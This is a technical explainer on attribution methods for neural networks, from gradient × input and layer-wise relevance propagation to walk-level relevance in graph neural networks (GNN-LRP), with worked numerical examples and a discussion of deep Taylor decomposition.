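# Attributing neural network predictions to paths and feature interactions

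## Relevance scores and layered networks: the background

A neural network computes its output in layers, each made up of many simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually through a simple nonlinear function. The most common of these functions, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Large networks have millions of weights or more, and nobody can tell by reading them why the network classified a particular molecule as toxic.

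Attribution methods try to answer that question for one prediction at a time. They divide the network's output for a given input among the things that produced it, and each one's share is its relevance. Most methods score only the individual input features, such as pixels, words or atoms. These explanations are called first-order attributions because they leave out combinations. Higher-order methods score paths through the layers, or pairs of features, but they use almost the same techniques as first-order methods.

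### Gradient × input

Attribution is trivial in a linear model because the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, so feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* names this transparency as a main reason why scientists like linear models. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) contrasts the product wᵢxᵢ with sensitivity analysis, which scores a pixel by the size of its weight alone. Under sensitivity analysis, a pixel that the classifier reacts to strongly gets a high score even in an image where the feature is absent.

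In a nonlinear network, which has no single weight per feature, the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the input's value gives gradient × input. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting that input to zero. In a ReLU network the estimate is exact as long as no ReLU switches on or off as the input goes to zero. Each ReLU acts as a gate that multiplies by one or zero depending on the input, and gradient × input holds all the gates fixed.

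Gradient × input can miss inputs that strongly affect the output. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network with two inputs whose output is 0.5 when both inputs are zero and 0.1 when both are −1. At −1 the network's only ReLU is off, so both gradients are zero. Gradient × input therefore gives both inputs a score of zero, even though the output has fallen by four fifths.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

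*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to what each contributed.

Write aᵢ for the activation of unit i (the number it passes up) and wᵢⱼ for the weight from i to a unit j in the next layer. The contribution of i to j is then zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and the rule is

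Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The fraction in brackets is the share of j's sum that came from i. The outer sum adds up the relevance that unit i gets from all the units above it. *EVO-LRP* (2025) calls this basic version LRP-0.

Suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 1 with weights 3 and −2. The inputs contribute 6 and −2, so the neuron's output is 4. If that is the output to explain, the first input gets a relevance score of (6/4) × 4 = 6 and the second gets (−2/4) × 4 = −2. A negative score marks evidence against the output. The two scores add up to 4, and this property, that relevance scores sum to the model's output, is called conservation. It holds from each layer to the next because the fractions at every neuron add up to one. *What is relevant in a text document?* states conservation for each layer, with the layer's scores adding up to the classifier's score for the class.

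Most neurons also add a constant, the bias. If the neuron above has a bias of 1, its output becomes 5, while its inputs still contribute 6 and −2. One option is to count the bias as a third input, with a relevance of 1. The other is to leave it out of the denominator, which spreads it over the real inputs and gives them relevances of 7.5 and −2.5. These two values add up to the output, but it's hard to say why a constant should be credited to the inputs.

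With the first option, LRP-0 turns out to be gradient × input in disguise. Shrikumar and colleagues show this by following relevance down through two layers, from unit k to unit j to unit i. With the bias counted, the denominator at each active neuron is just its own activation, so the relevance that takes this route is

(aᵢwᵢⱼ / aⱼ) · (aⱼwⱼₖ / aₖ) · Rₖ

The middle activation aⱼ cancels. If k is the output and starts with relevance equal to its own activation, aₖ cancels too. This leaves aᵢwᵢⱼwⱼₖ, and summing over the active units j gives aᵢ times the gradient. A ReLU that is off contributes nothing under either method. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) states the same equivalence as a proposition for networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

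So LRP-0 has the same problems as gradient × input, including noise and the one with the switched-off ReLU. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, point to the "shattering" of gradients in deep networks, which makes them erratic and an unreliable basis for scores. The reason to use LRP anyway is that its rule can be changed.

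### What γ does

The variant that matters most for path scores is LRP-γ. It replaces every weight wᵢⱼ, in the numerator and the denominator alike, by

wᵢⱼ + γ · max(0, wᵢⱼ)

where γ is zero or a positive number that the user picks. Negative weights stay as they are and positive ones grow by a factor of 1 + γ. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so in the hidden layers this amounts to enlarging the positive contributions. Setting γ = 0 gives LRP-0 back.

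For the neuron with contributions 6 and −2, setting γ = 1 changes them to 12 and −2, which add up to 10. The output of 4 is then split into scores of 4.8 and −0.8, compared with 6 and −2 under LRP-0. As γ grows, the scores approach 4 and 0.

The change looks modest here, but it is much larger where contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron receives 6 and −5.9. It passes up only 0.1, and if that value reaches the output unchanged, the neuron hardly matters. LRP-0 still gives the units below it scores of 6 and −5.9. With γ = 1 they get about 0.2 and −0.1. A deep network has many such neurons, and under LRP-0 their large, opposed scores accumulate across layers and show up as speckle on an image.

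Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, put limits on the effect. When γ grows without end, only positive contributions count, and if one unit of relevance enters at the top, every score below lies between 0 and 1 however large the weights are. Their comparable bound for gradients grows with the weights. (A bound on the size of the scores doesn't make them correct, of course.)

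Papers differ on which rule removes noise. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) recommends LRP-γ for emphasising positive contributions and LRP-ε, which adds a small constant ε to the denominator, for reducing noise. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) credits both rules with removing some noise. LRP-ε absorbs relevance where contributions conflict, so it conserves the total only approximately. With ε = 0.1, a neuron whose contributions sum to 4 passes on 4/4.1 of its relevance, about 98%, but one whose contributions sum to 0.1 passes on only half. LRP-γ conserves the total and gives more weight to positive contributions.

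A drawback of the shift, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), is that under some LRP rules a feature with no effect on the output can still receive relevance. A small example shows how this happens with γ. Suppose an input x = 1 feeds two hidden units that both copy it, a second input u = 1 feeds a third that also copies its input, and the output is the first hidden unit minus the second plus the third. The output is 1, and x has no effect on it because its two copies cancel. LRP-0 gives x a score of 0 and u a score of 1. With γ = 1, the contributions of the three hidden units become 2, −1 and 2, and x receives a score of 1/3.

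Whether that trade is worth making is an empirical question, and so far practitioners have mixed the rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that applying different rules to different layers, with the γ rule in the upper layers of deep classifiers, gives maps more faithful to the model's behaviour than any single rule does. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* criticises the whole family of methods because someone has to tune the settings for each dataset. The network does not determine the value of γ, so two people can explain the same prediction with different scores that both conserve the output.

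### A whole pass as a product of matrices

One step of LRP is a matrix multiplication. List the relevances of the units in layer l as a vector r(l), and put the fractions by which layer l divides its relevance into a table T(l), the propagation matrix, with one row for each unit below and one column for each unit above. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, write the step as r(l−1) = T(l) r(l). A complete pass through L layers is then

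r(0) = T(1) T(2) ⋯ T(L) r(L)

Binder and colleagues point out the parallel with ordinary gradients, where the chain rule multiplies one matrix of derivatives per layer. LRP also multiplies one matrix per layer, but uses propagation matrices instead of derivatives. Conservation then means that every column of every propagation matrix sums to 1. Such matrices resemble tables of transition probabilities, except that their entries can be negative or larger than 1. LRP-γ meets the column-sum condition, but LRP-ε does not, and its column sums differ between neurons in the same layer.

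A two-layer network makes this concrete. Keep the inputs 2 and 1 and the neuron with weights 3 and −2, now hidden unit h₁, with activation 4. Add a hidden unit h₂ with weights −1 and 4, so that its activation is −2 + 4 = 2. Let the output be h₁ + 2h₂ = 8. Under LRP-0 the propagation matrix of the lower layer is

| | from h₁ | from h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| to the first input | 1.5 | −1 |
| to the second input | −0.5 | 2 |

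The upper matrix is a single column that gives each hidden unit half the output, or 4, because h₁ and 2h₂ are both 4. The first input receives 1.5 × 4 = 6 through h₁ and −1 × 4 = −4 through h₂, for a total of 2. The second receives −2 through h₁ and 8 through h₂, for a total of 6. The two scores sum to the output, 8, as they should.

The first input's score of 2 is small because it is the sum of two contributions that are larger in magnitude but have opposite signs. The matrix product gives only this sum, whereas a separate score for each path would show both contributions.

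### Networks that read a graph

Routes matter most in graph neural networks, whose input is a graph: a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the words of a sentence and the grammatical links between them. The network keeps a list of numbers for each node and updates all the lists in every layer. Stack the lists as the rows of a matrix H, one row per node. Schnake and colleagues split the update from layer t−1 to layer t into two steps:

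- aggregate: Zₜ = ΛHₜ₋₁
- combine: Hₜ = Cₜ(Zₜ), with Cₜ acting on each node's row separately

The matrix Λ represents the input graph. In the simplest case, it has 1s on the diagonal and wherever an edge joins two nodes, and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying by Λ therefore gives each node the sum of its own numbers and its neighbours'. This is called message passing. The combine step is a small neural network, often a single layer of weights followed by a ReLU, which turns that sum into new numbers for the node. After the last layer, a read-out function produces the prediction, for example by averaging over all nodes and applying another small network.

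An ordinary network receives its input once, at the first layer. Here the nodes' starting values enter at the first layer, but the graph enters at every layer through Λ, as part of the network's connections.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, apply LRP to a graph network by unfolding it into an ordinary layered network, in which every node has its own copy of the neurons in every layer. The contribution of a neuron in node J to a neuron in node K is its activation times the weight, as before, but also times the entry of Λ that links J to K. If no edge joins the two nodes, the contribution is zero and no relevance passes between them.

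Running LRP down to the input layer and adding up the relevance scores of each node's neurons gives one score per node. This is a good first-order attribution, but it can mislead. An example is a chain of three nodes, A–B–C, where each node holds one number and the combine step leaves the numbers unchanged. A starts at 1, and B and C start at 0.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
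| after layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| after layer 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If the read-out sums the last row, the output is 5. B and C started at zero, so their scores are 0 and A gets all 5, and conservation holds exactly. But deleting B and its edges from the graph reduces the output to 1, because four of the five units reached the read-out through B.

B's score of zero is correct, because the score covers only the starting value, and B's starting value contributed nothing. Schnake and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the method decomposing the output over the starting values, when the input of interest is the graph Λ. A node's score may reflect only its role in the first layer, and it doesn't show whether the node matters by itself or because of its neighbours.

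Xiong and colleagues (2022) give a chemical example of this. They explain a network's prediction that a molecule causes mutations, where the strong indicator is a nitro group (NO₂) together with the carbon ring next to it. A first-order method can credit only single atoms, as if each caused mutations on its own.

Node scores also omit the layer in which information moved from one node to another. In the three-node example, some of the information that reaches B moves there from A in the first layer and some in the second, and A's score of 5 combines the two. To separate them, a method has to score each walk, meaning each sequence of nodes that information can follow from the first layer to the last.

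## The relevance of a walk through the layers

A walk consists of one graph node for the input and one for each layer, so in a two-layer network it is a sequence of three nodes. In the chain A–B–C, where only A starts with a nonzero value, information can take five walks to the read-out: AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB and ABC. (A repeated letter means the information stays at that node for one layer.) Each walk contributes 1 to the output of 5. Four of the five include B, so the walk scores explain why deleting B reduces the output to 1, which the node scores could not.

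Weights and ReLUs complicate simple counting in a trained network. GNN-LRP, which Schnake and colleagues proposed in 2020, handles both. Its derivation starts from an exact result about networks without biases, then gives up some exactness to reduce noise.

### A graph network as a polynomial

A graph network with T layers multiplies by the matrix Λ once per layer. If everything else in the network is linear, the output is a polynomial in the entries of Λ, and every term contains exactly T of them.

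A graph with two nodes, A and B, is enough to show this. A starts at 2 and B at 4. Each node has a self-connection of weight 1, and an edge of weight 0.5 joins them. The network has two linear layers whose weights are all 1, and the read-out adds up the final node values.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| start | 2 | 4 |
| after layer 1 | 4 | 5 |
| after layer 2 | 6.5 | 7 |

The output is 13.5. Now write a and b for the self-connections of A and B, and e for the edge between them, and do the same calculation with letters:

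output = 2a² + 6ae + 6e² + 6be + 4b²

With a = b = 1 and e = 0.5, the five terms are 2, 3, 1.5, 3 and 4. Each is the joint contribution of two edges, if a self-connection counts as an edge. The five terms are the scores of the five "bags of edges", Schnake and colleagues' term for unordered collections of T edges in which the same edge can occur more than once.

A first-order attribution to the edges would get this wrong. Gradient × input for the edge e is (6a + 12e + 6b)e = 9, but deleting the edge lowers the output by only 7.5, to 6. The discrepancy comes from differentiating the term 6e², which counts the edge once for each layer in which it occurs. Over all three entries, gradient × input adds up to 27, twice the output. In a network of depth T, it would add up to T times the output.

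The remedy is a Taylor expansion of higher order. A Taylor expansion rebuilds a function from its derivatives at some reference point. First-order terms use the slope in one variable at a time, and terms of order T use derivatives with respect to T variables together, so they capture joint effects. For a bag containing the edges λ₁ to λ_T, the term is

R(bag) = (1/α!) · (∂ᵀf / ∂λ₁ … ∂λ_T) · λ₁ ⋯ λ_T

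The factor α! corrects for repeated edges. It is the product of the factorials of the number of times each edge occurs in the bag. For the bag containing e twice, the second derivative is 12 and α! is 2, which gives ½ × 12 × 0.25 = 1.5, as before.

Real networks have ReLUs, and Proposition 1 of Schnake and colleagues covers them. It states that the bag scores still sum to the output if the combine steps and the read-out meet two conditions:

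- They are piecewise linear, meaning that they consist of linear pieces, as any network of ReLUs does.
- They are positively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying their input by a positive number s multiplies their output by s as well.

A ReLU layer without biases meets both conditions, and so does a read-out that averages over nodes. Adding a bias violates the second condition. Computing a vector's length violates the first, which was a problem when Schnake and colleagues wanted to explain a network that predicts the size of a molecule's dipole moment (a vector describing how its electric charge is distributed). They instead explained the component of the vector along its predicted direction, holding that direction fixed.

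The proof takes sΛ as its reference point, a copy of the graph with every connection scaled down by s, and lets s shrink towards zero. Scaling the connections multiplies every sum in layer t by sᵗ. No sum changes sign, so no ReLU switches on or off, and the network stays on a single polynomial piece whose terms all have degree T. Taylor terms of order below T still contain entries of the shrunken graph in their derivatives, so they vanish in the limit. Terms of order above T are zero because differentiating a polynomial of degree T more than T times leaves nothing. Only the terms of order T survive. (Expanding at exactly zero wouldn't work, since every ReLU would sit at its kink, where the slope is undefined.)

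So the result is exact, but it describes only the polynomial piece that contains the input. Like gradient × input, it holds all the gates fixed.

### From bags to walks

A bag leaves out the order of its edges. The walks AAB and BAA both use A's self-connection once and the edge between A and B once, so both belong to the bag ae, whose score is 3. But in AAB, A's starting value stays at A in the first layer and moves to B in the second. In BAA, B's starting value moves to A in the first layer and stays there in the second.

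Giving each layer its own copy of Λ separates the walks in a bag, so that e becomes e₁ in the first layer and e₂ in the second. The output is linear in each copy because each layer multiplies by its copy only once. Differentiating by two entries of the same copy therefore gives zero, and the remaining derivatives take exactly one edge from each layer. Of these, only the sequences whose edges join end to end, which are walks, contribute. The correction for repeats also disappears, because each ordering appears α! times in the sum, which cancels the division by α!. This argument underlies Proposition 2 of Schnake and colleagues, which states that the score of a bag is the sum of the scores of its walks.

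In the two-node network, the score of a walk is its starting value times the two connections it uses:

| Walk | Starting value | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Score | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | aa |
| AAB | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | ae |
| ABA | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ee |
| ABB | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | be |
| BBB | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | bb |
| BBA | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | be |
| BAB | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | ee |
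| BAA | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | ae |

The eight scores sum to 13.5. AAB contributes 1 and BAA contributes 2 to the bag's score of 3. Adding up walk scores gives the bag scores, but the bag scores don't determine the walk scores. AAB and BAA share a bag only because the edge between A and B counts as undirected here. If A-to-B and B-to-A were separate entries of Λ, only ABA and BAB would share a bag, because they use the same two directed edges in opposite orders.

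Node scores are also sums of walk scores. The walks that start at A add up to 4.5 and those that start at B to 9, which are the scores gradient × input gives the two nodes. Grouping the walks by their middle node gives 6 for A and 7.5 for B, and grouping them by their last node gives 6.5 and 7. A's share of the output rises from a third at the input to almost half at the top. A first-order explanation shows only the split at the input.

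In a linear network, walk scores also predict how much the output changes when an edge is deleted. The scores of the six walks that use the edge between A and B add up to 7.5, and deleting the edge lowers the output by exactly that amount. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey et al., 2025) proves a version of this for deletions in a single layer. For example, removing the connection from A to B in only the first layer disables ABA and ABB, which together score 1.5, and the output falls from 13.5 to 12. The equality doesn't carry over to ReLU networks, where, as He and colleagues point out, removing an edge can switch neurons on or off in ways that are hard to predict. The network then moves to a polynomial piece with different coefficients.

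### One edge at a time

Computing a derivative of order T directly is hopeless for a large network. Because each layer now has its own copy of the graph, however, a chain of ordinary first derivatives gives the same result. Let K, L and M be the last three nodes of a walk. The calculation starts at the top by attributing the output to the last edge:

R(L, M) = (∂f / ∂λ_LM) · λ_LM

This score depends on the activations of node L one layer down, and those depend in turn on the edge from K to L. So the next step treats the score itself as the function to explain:

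R(K, L, M) = (∂R(L, M) / ∂λ_KL) · λ_KL

Repeating this down to the input gives the score of the complete walk. Each step applies gradient × input to the result of the step above it, so Schnake and colleagues call the method GNN-GI.

The last edge of AAB runs from A to B in the second layer. A's activation there is 4 and the edge has weight 0.5, so the edge gets a score of 2. Of A's activation, 2 stayed at A and 2 came from B, so attributing the edge's score to the first-layer connections gives 1 to AAB and 1 to BAB.

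Nodes in real networks hold many numbers, so a walk can be defined in two ways. A neuron-level walk fixes one neuron in each layer. A node-level walk fixes only the node and sums over its neurons. He and colleagues write the GNN-GI score of a neuron-level walk as the starting feature multiplied by the derivative of each neuron in the walk with respect to the one below it. In a ReLU network, this derivative is the weight times the graph connection if the upper neuron is on, and zero if it is off.

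The sums get large quickly. Schnake and colleagues trained a two-layer network on synthetic graphs, with one input number per node and 128 neurons per node in each layer. A node-level walk in that network sums over 128 × 128 = 16,384 neuron-level walks. Positive and negative terms can cancel in the sum, so the score of a node-level walk can hide opposed contributions, just as the score of a node can hide opposed walks.

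Another method, Graph Output Attribution (GOAt), expands the output of a graph network into a sum of products, and He and colleagues show that each product is the GNN-GI score of one neuron-level walk. GOAt then divides each product equally among its factors, which include the edges, the weights and the gates. It also adjusts for how the other factors affect whether a gate is open, which GNN-GI ignores.

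### Replacing the gradient with LRP

GNN-GI inherits the weaknesses of gradient × input, including its noise in deep networks. GNN-LRP keeps the nested calculation and replaces each gradient × input step with a step of LRP. The simplest case is the graph convolutional network, whose combine step is one table of weights followed by a ReLU. Take a neuron j in node J, and let K be the next node up the walk. The rule is

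R(j, K, L, …) = Σₖ ( λ_JK hⱼ w′ⱼₖ / Σᵢ λ_IK hᵢ w′ᵢₖ ) · R(k, L, …)

Here hⱼ is the activation of neuron j, and w′ is the weight modified by the γ rule. The denominator sums the contributions to neuron k from every neuron i of every node I. The outer sum runs only over the neurons k of node K.

That restriction is the only difference from ordinary LRP, which sums over all the neurons above. Each propagation matrix can be divided into blocks, one for each pair of nodes. Ordinary LRP multiplies the whole matrices, whereas GNN-LRP multiplies one block from each layer. Summing the results over all possible choices of blocks gives the full product, so walk scores summed by starting node equal the node scores of ordinary LRP.

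The score of AAB is the same under this rule. At the top, B has 7 units of relevance. A contributed 2 of the 7, and 2 of the 4 units in A's activation came from A's starting value, so the score is 7 × 2/7 × 2/4 = 1. The value of γ makes no difference here because all the contributions are positive and grow by the same factor. It matters when contributions have opposite signs, because with γ = 0 a neuron whose inputs nearly cancel passes large scores of opposite sign down two sets of walks.

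Other architectures need variants of the rule. In a graph isomorphism network (GIN), the combine step is a small network of several layers. Ordinary LRP first passes the relevance back through that network, within a single node, and a second step divides it among the neighbours. Spectral networks use several versions of the graph matrix in one layer, so their rule sums the contributions from all of them. SchNet, a network that predicts properties of molecules, lacks the sequence of ReLU, weights and ReLU that LRP-γ needs, so Schnake and colleagues had to set γ to zero, which makes GNN-LRP identical to GNN-GI.

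Walks can be defined without a graph. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023) notes that its search methods work for any feed-forward network, with blocks of neurons in place of nodes.

### One walk from automatic differentiation

Software for training neural networks already computes gradients automatically. Schnake and colleagues found a way to make it return walk scores, so nobody has to program these sums by hand.

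They first write the relevance of a neuron as its activation times a factor c, so that R(k, L, …) = hₖ · c(k, L, …). If pₖ stands for the denominator of the LRP rule, the rule becomes

c(j, K, L, …) = Σₖ λ_JK w′ⱼₖ · (hₖ / pₖ) · c(k, L, …)

This looks almost like the chain rule. The product λ_JK w′ⱼₖ is the derivative of pₖ with respect to hⱼ, and the remaining difference is the ratio hₖ/pₖ. To get the software to compute c, they rewrite each layer of the network in three steps:

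1. Compute p, using the enlarged weights.
2. Multiply p by h/p, and tell the software to treat this ratio as a constant. The result equals the original activation h, so the network's output doesn't change, but its derivative is now the derivative of p times the ratio.
3. Choose the node that the walk visits in this layer, and tell the software to treat the activations of all other nodes as constants too. No gradient can then pass through them.

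The third step is to apply a mask in every layer, so that the gradient of the output with respect to the starting node's features contains only the contribution of one walk. Multiplying each feature by its gradient and summing the products gives the walk's score.

For the walk AAB, the masks let the gradient through only at A in the first layer and only at B in the second. The gradient with respect to A's starting value is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and multiplying it by that value, 2, gives a score of 1. Without masks, the gradient would be 2.25 and the score 4.5, which is the node score of A. Removing the mask from a single layer sums the scores over every node the walk could visit in that layer.

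Computing the relevance of each walk requires a separate pass through the network. Under Xiong and colleagues' definition, a graph of M nodes has up to Mᵀ⁺¹ walks in a network of depth T, so computing them one by one soon becomes too slow.

DIG, a software library for deep learning on graphs, contains such a loop. It sets γ to 2 in the first graph layer and to 1 in the later ones, and adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. In its code for graph isomorphism networks, the combine step enlarges all the weights by the same factor, whereas the γ rule would enlarge only the positive ones. The factor cancels out of the fractions, so apart from the effect of biases, that part of the calculation is LRP-0 whatever the value of γ.

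### What biases do to the total

Proposition 1 no longer holds exactly when a layer has a bias, because such a layer is not positively homogeneous. If both nodes in the example have a bias of −1 in the first layer, their activations after that layer fall to 3 and 4, and the output falls to 10.5. But the gradients stay the same, so the GNN-GI scores of the walks still add up to 13.5, which is 3 more than the output.

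With GNN-LRP, the result depends on whether the denominator includes the bias. If it doesn't, the walks absorb the bias and their scores sum to 10.5. If it does, a positive γ reduces the error without removing it. With γ = 1, the contributions from the inputs double while the bias stays at −1, so the bias is a smaller part of each denominator and the scores sum to about 11.8. This agrees with Schnake and colleagues' remark that LRP conserves the prediction better than gradient × input when biases are negative. In their synthetic graph experiments, they forced all biases to be zero or negative during training to avoid what they call "unexplainable factors".

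### The deep Taylor argument

A more basic difficulty is that when γ is above zero, GNN-LRP scores, unlike GNN-GI scores, are not exact terms of a Taylor expansion of the network. Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that they correspond to no particular analytical form. Conservation doesn't make up for this. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, observe that giving all the relevance in an image to its first pixel would also satisfy conservation.

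Schnake and colleagues justify GNN-LRP with deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues developed to provide a theoretical basis for the rules of ordinary LRP, which practitioners had chosen heuristically. A Taylor expansion of the whole network requires a root point, an input similar to the actual one for which the output is zero. For a network that detects buildings, this might be the same photograph with the building blurred. Finding such a point is slow and sometimes impossible, so Montavon and colleagues expand each neuron separately, using root points that are easy to calculate.

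The choice of root point determines the LRP rule. For the neuron with contributions 6 and −2, we reach the root for LRP-0 by shrinking both contributions at the same proportional rate until the output is zero, which happens only when both contributions are zero. The differences between the original contributions and those at the root are 6 and −2, which are the LRP-0 scores. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, the positive contribution shrinks at twice the proportional rate of the negative one. The output then reaches zero when the contributions are 1.2 and −1.2, and the differences are 4.8 and −0.8, which are the LRP-γ scores.

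For a walk, the variables in these small expansions are the graph's connections. The argument works downwards from the top in three steps, which Schnake and colleagues check for the graph convolutional network:

1. Assume that the relevance arriving at neuron k is its activation times a factor, hₖ · c(k, L, …), and that the factor stays roughly constant when the activations below change a little.
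2. Treat the factor as exactly constant. The relevance is then an ordinary ReLU neuron multiplied by a number, and LRP-γ can divide it among the connections that lead into the neuron.
3. Add up the results over the neurons of node K, and check that the relevance of neuron j in the layer below again has the form hⱼ · c(j, K, L, …), with a new factor that is roughly constant. If it does, the argument can start again one layer down.

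The check in the third step excludes a rule that looks just as natural, which first adds up the contributions of all the neurons in a node and only then enlarges the positive sums. The result of that rule can't be written as an activation times a factor of the required kind, so the argument can't continue past one layer.

How constant the factor is for the rule that passes depends on the ratio hₖ/pₖ it contains. When γ is zero and there are no biases, this ratio is exactly 1 for any active neuron, so no approximation is needed. When γ is positive, the ratio varies, but Schnake and colleagues argue that it varies little because each activation enters only through sums over many neurons. That is plausible for most neurons. For the neuron with contributions 6 and −2, setting γ = 1 gives a ratio of 0.4, and raising the first contribution by 1% changes the ratio by only 0.3%. But for contributions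 of 6 and −5.9, the same 1% increase raises the ratio by more than half. The assumption is weakest for neurons whose inputs nearly cancel, which are the neurons for which people use γ.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object to the whole approach. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is valid only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, meaning that one can move between them without the gradient changing. The method doesn't enforce this. They tested it on a small untrained network with three layers of ten neurons and 1,000 random inputs. With γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input. Points in different regions can also share a gradient, so at most 38.7% of the root points were in the same region as their inputs.

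They also prove that, for ReLU networks, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to gradient × input, measured from the root point, if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly. If the root points move with the input, a suitable choice of movement can produce any explanation. Their proofs concern scores for input features, but a graph network unfolded into layers is a network of the same type, and the argument for walks makes the same assumption about a constant factor. The deep Taylor argument therefore seems to make GNN-LRP understandable without showing that its scores are correct.

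The case for a positive γ is therefore mostly empirical. Schnake and colleagues report that GNN-LRP predicts the effect of adding or removing nodes better than GNN-GI in every network they tested where the two methods differ. But a larger γ isn't always better. When γ grows without limit, the propagation matrices contain no negative entries, and products of many such matrices become nearly insensitive to the top layers. Sixt and Landgraf tested this extreme rule on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, and the explanation of a wrong answer looked the same as that of the right one. The effect builds up with depth, so it should matter less in a graph network with two or three layers than in a deep image classifier. For one such classifier, Schnake and colleagues used a γ of 0.5 in the lowest block they analysed, halved it in each block above, and set it to zero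 in the final layers.

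## Summing and searching walks without listing them all

A graph of M nodes has up to Mᴸ⁺¹ walks through a network of L layers. With 25 nodes and three layers, that is 390,625 walks, and with 1,000 nodes and four layers, it is 10¹⁵. Many of these sequences score zero because they step between unconnected nodes, but the number of remaining walks still multiplies with each added layer.

People usually want the total score for a group of walks, such as those that stay inside one part of a molecule, or a short list of the highest-scoring walks, rather than all 390,625 scores. Both can be found without scoring every walk, because LRP scores a neuron-level walk by multiplying one fraction per layer.

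### A walk as a route through a Markov chain

Suppose a walk starts at neuron i of the input, goes to neuron j in the first layer and ends at neuron k in the second. Its score is

R(i, j, k) = T(1)ᵢⱼ · T(2)ⱼₖ · r(2)ₖ

Here r(2)ₖ is the relevance of k at the top, T(2)ⱼₖ is the fraction of it that LRP passes down to j, and T(1)ᵢⱼ is the fraction of j's relevance that goes on to i. Each additional layer adds one fraction. Within a walk, each fraction depends only on the two neurons it links.

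Xiong and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a walk's score has the same form as the probability of a route through a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of each step depends only on the current position. They imagine a particle that starts somewhere in the top layer and moves down one layer at a time. The probability of its route is the probability of the starting point times the probability of each step. Replacing the starting probability with the top relevance, and the step probabilities with the entries of the propagation matrices, gives the score of the walk.

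The two-node network from the previous section has one neuron per node, so its fractions fit in a small table. A starts at 2 and B at 4. The output is 13.5, of which 6.5 comes from A and 7 from B at the top of the network.

| | from A, layer 2 | from B, layer 2 | from A, layer 1 | from B, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to A | 4/6.5 | 2/7 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| to B | 2.5/6.5 | 5/7 | 1/2 | 4/5 |

A particle starts at B with probability 7/13.5, moves to A with probability 2/7 and then stays at A with probability 1/2. It therefore follows the walk AAB from top to bottom with probability 1/13.5. This equals the walk's share of the output, since AAB has a score of 1 and the output is 13.5.

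In a trained network the analogy is only formal, because a path's fraction of the output can be negative. The small network in the first section had an output of 8 and a path that scored −4, and a particle can't take a route with a probability of −4/8. Walk scores can still be summed with ordinary algebra, but negative fractions complicate the search for the highest score.

### The relevance of a subgraph

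Schnake and colleagues define the relevance of a subgraph as the summed relevance of all walks that never leave it. In the two-node example, A alone gets 2, from the walk AAA, and B alone gets 4, from BBB. The remaining 7.5 comes from walks that cross between the nodes.

A larger subgraph contains many walks, and the way to avoid listing them is the distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c). Walks that share their lower part also share the fractions for that part. It is therefore enough to add up everything above the shared part and multiply once. Doing this in every layer gives the rule that Xiong and colleagues call sGNN-LRP (the s stands for subgraph):

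r_J(l−1) = Σ T_JK(l) · r_K(l), summed over the nodes K in the subgraph

Here r_K(l) lists the relevances of node K's neurons in layer l, and T_JK(l) is the block of the propagation matrix that leads from K down to J. The calculation starts with the relevances of the subgraph's nodes in the top layer and ends by summing the relevance that reaches those nodes in the input. At each step, GNN-LRP follows a single node K, while sGNN-LRP sums over all nodes in the subgraph.

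The three-node chain A–B–C illustrates the rule. Its output was 5, with 2 at A, 2 at B and 1 at C. To score the subgraph of A and B, we drop C's 1. A's 2 and B's 2 each came half from A and half from B one layer down, so after one step A and B hold 2 each. Both of these values came entirely from A's starting value, so A ends up with 4, the total of the four walks that avoid C. The network would also output 4 if C were missing from the graph, but the two values match exactly only because the network is linear.

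If the subgraph is the whole graph, the rule becomes ordinary LRP, and each node's score is a sum of walk scores, as in the two-node example. Xiong and colleagues derive the same result for any feed-forward network, where the LRP score of an input neuron is the sum of the scores of all paths that start there. So an ordinary relevance map includes every path score, but adds together those that start at the same neuron.

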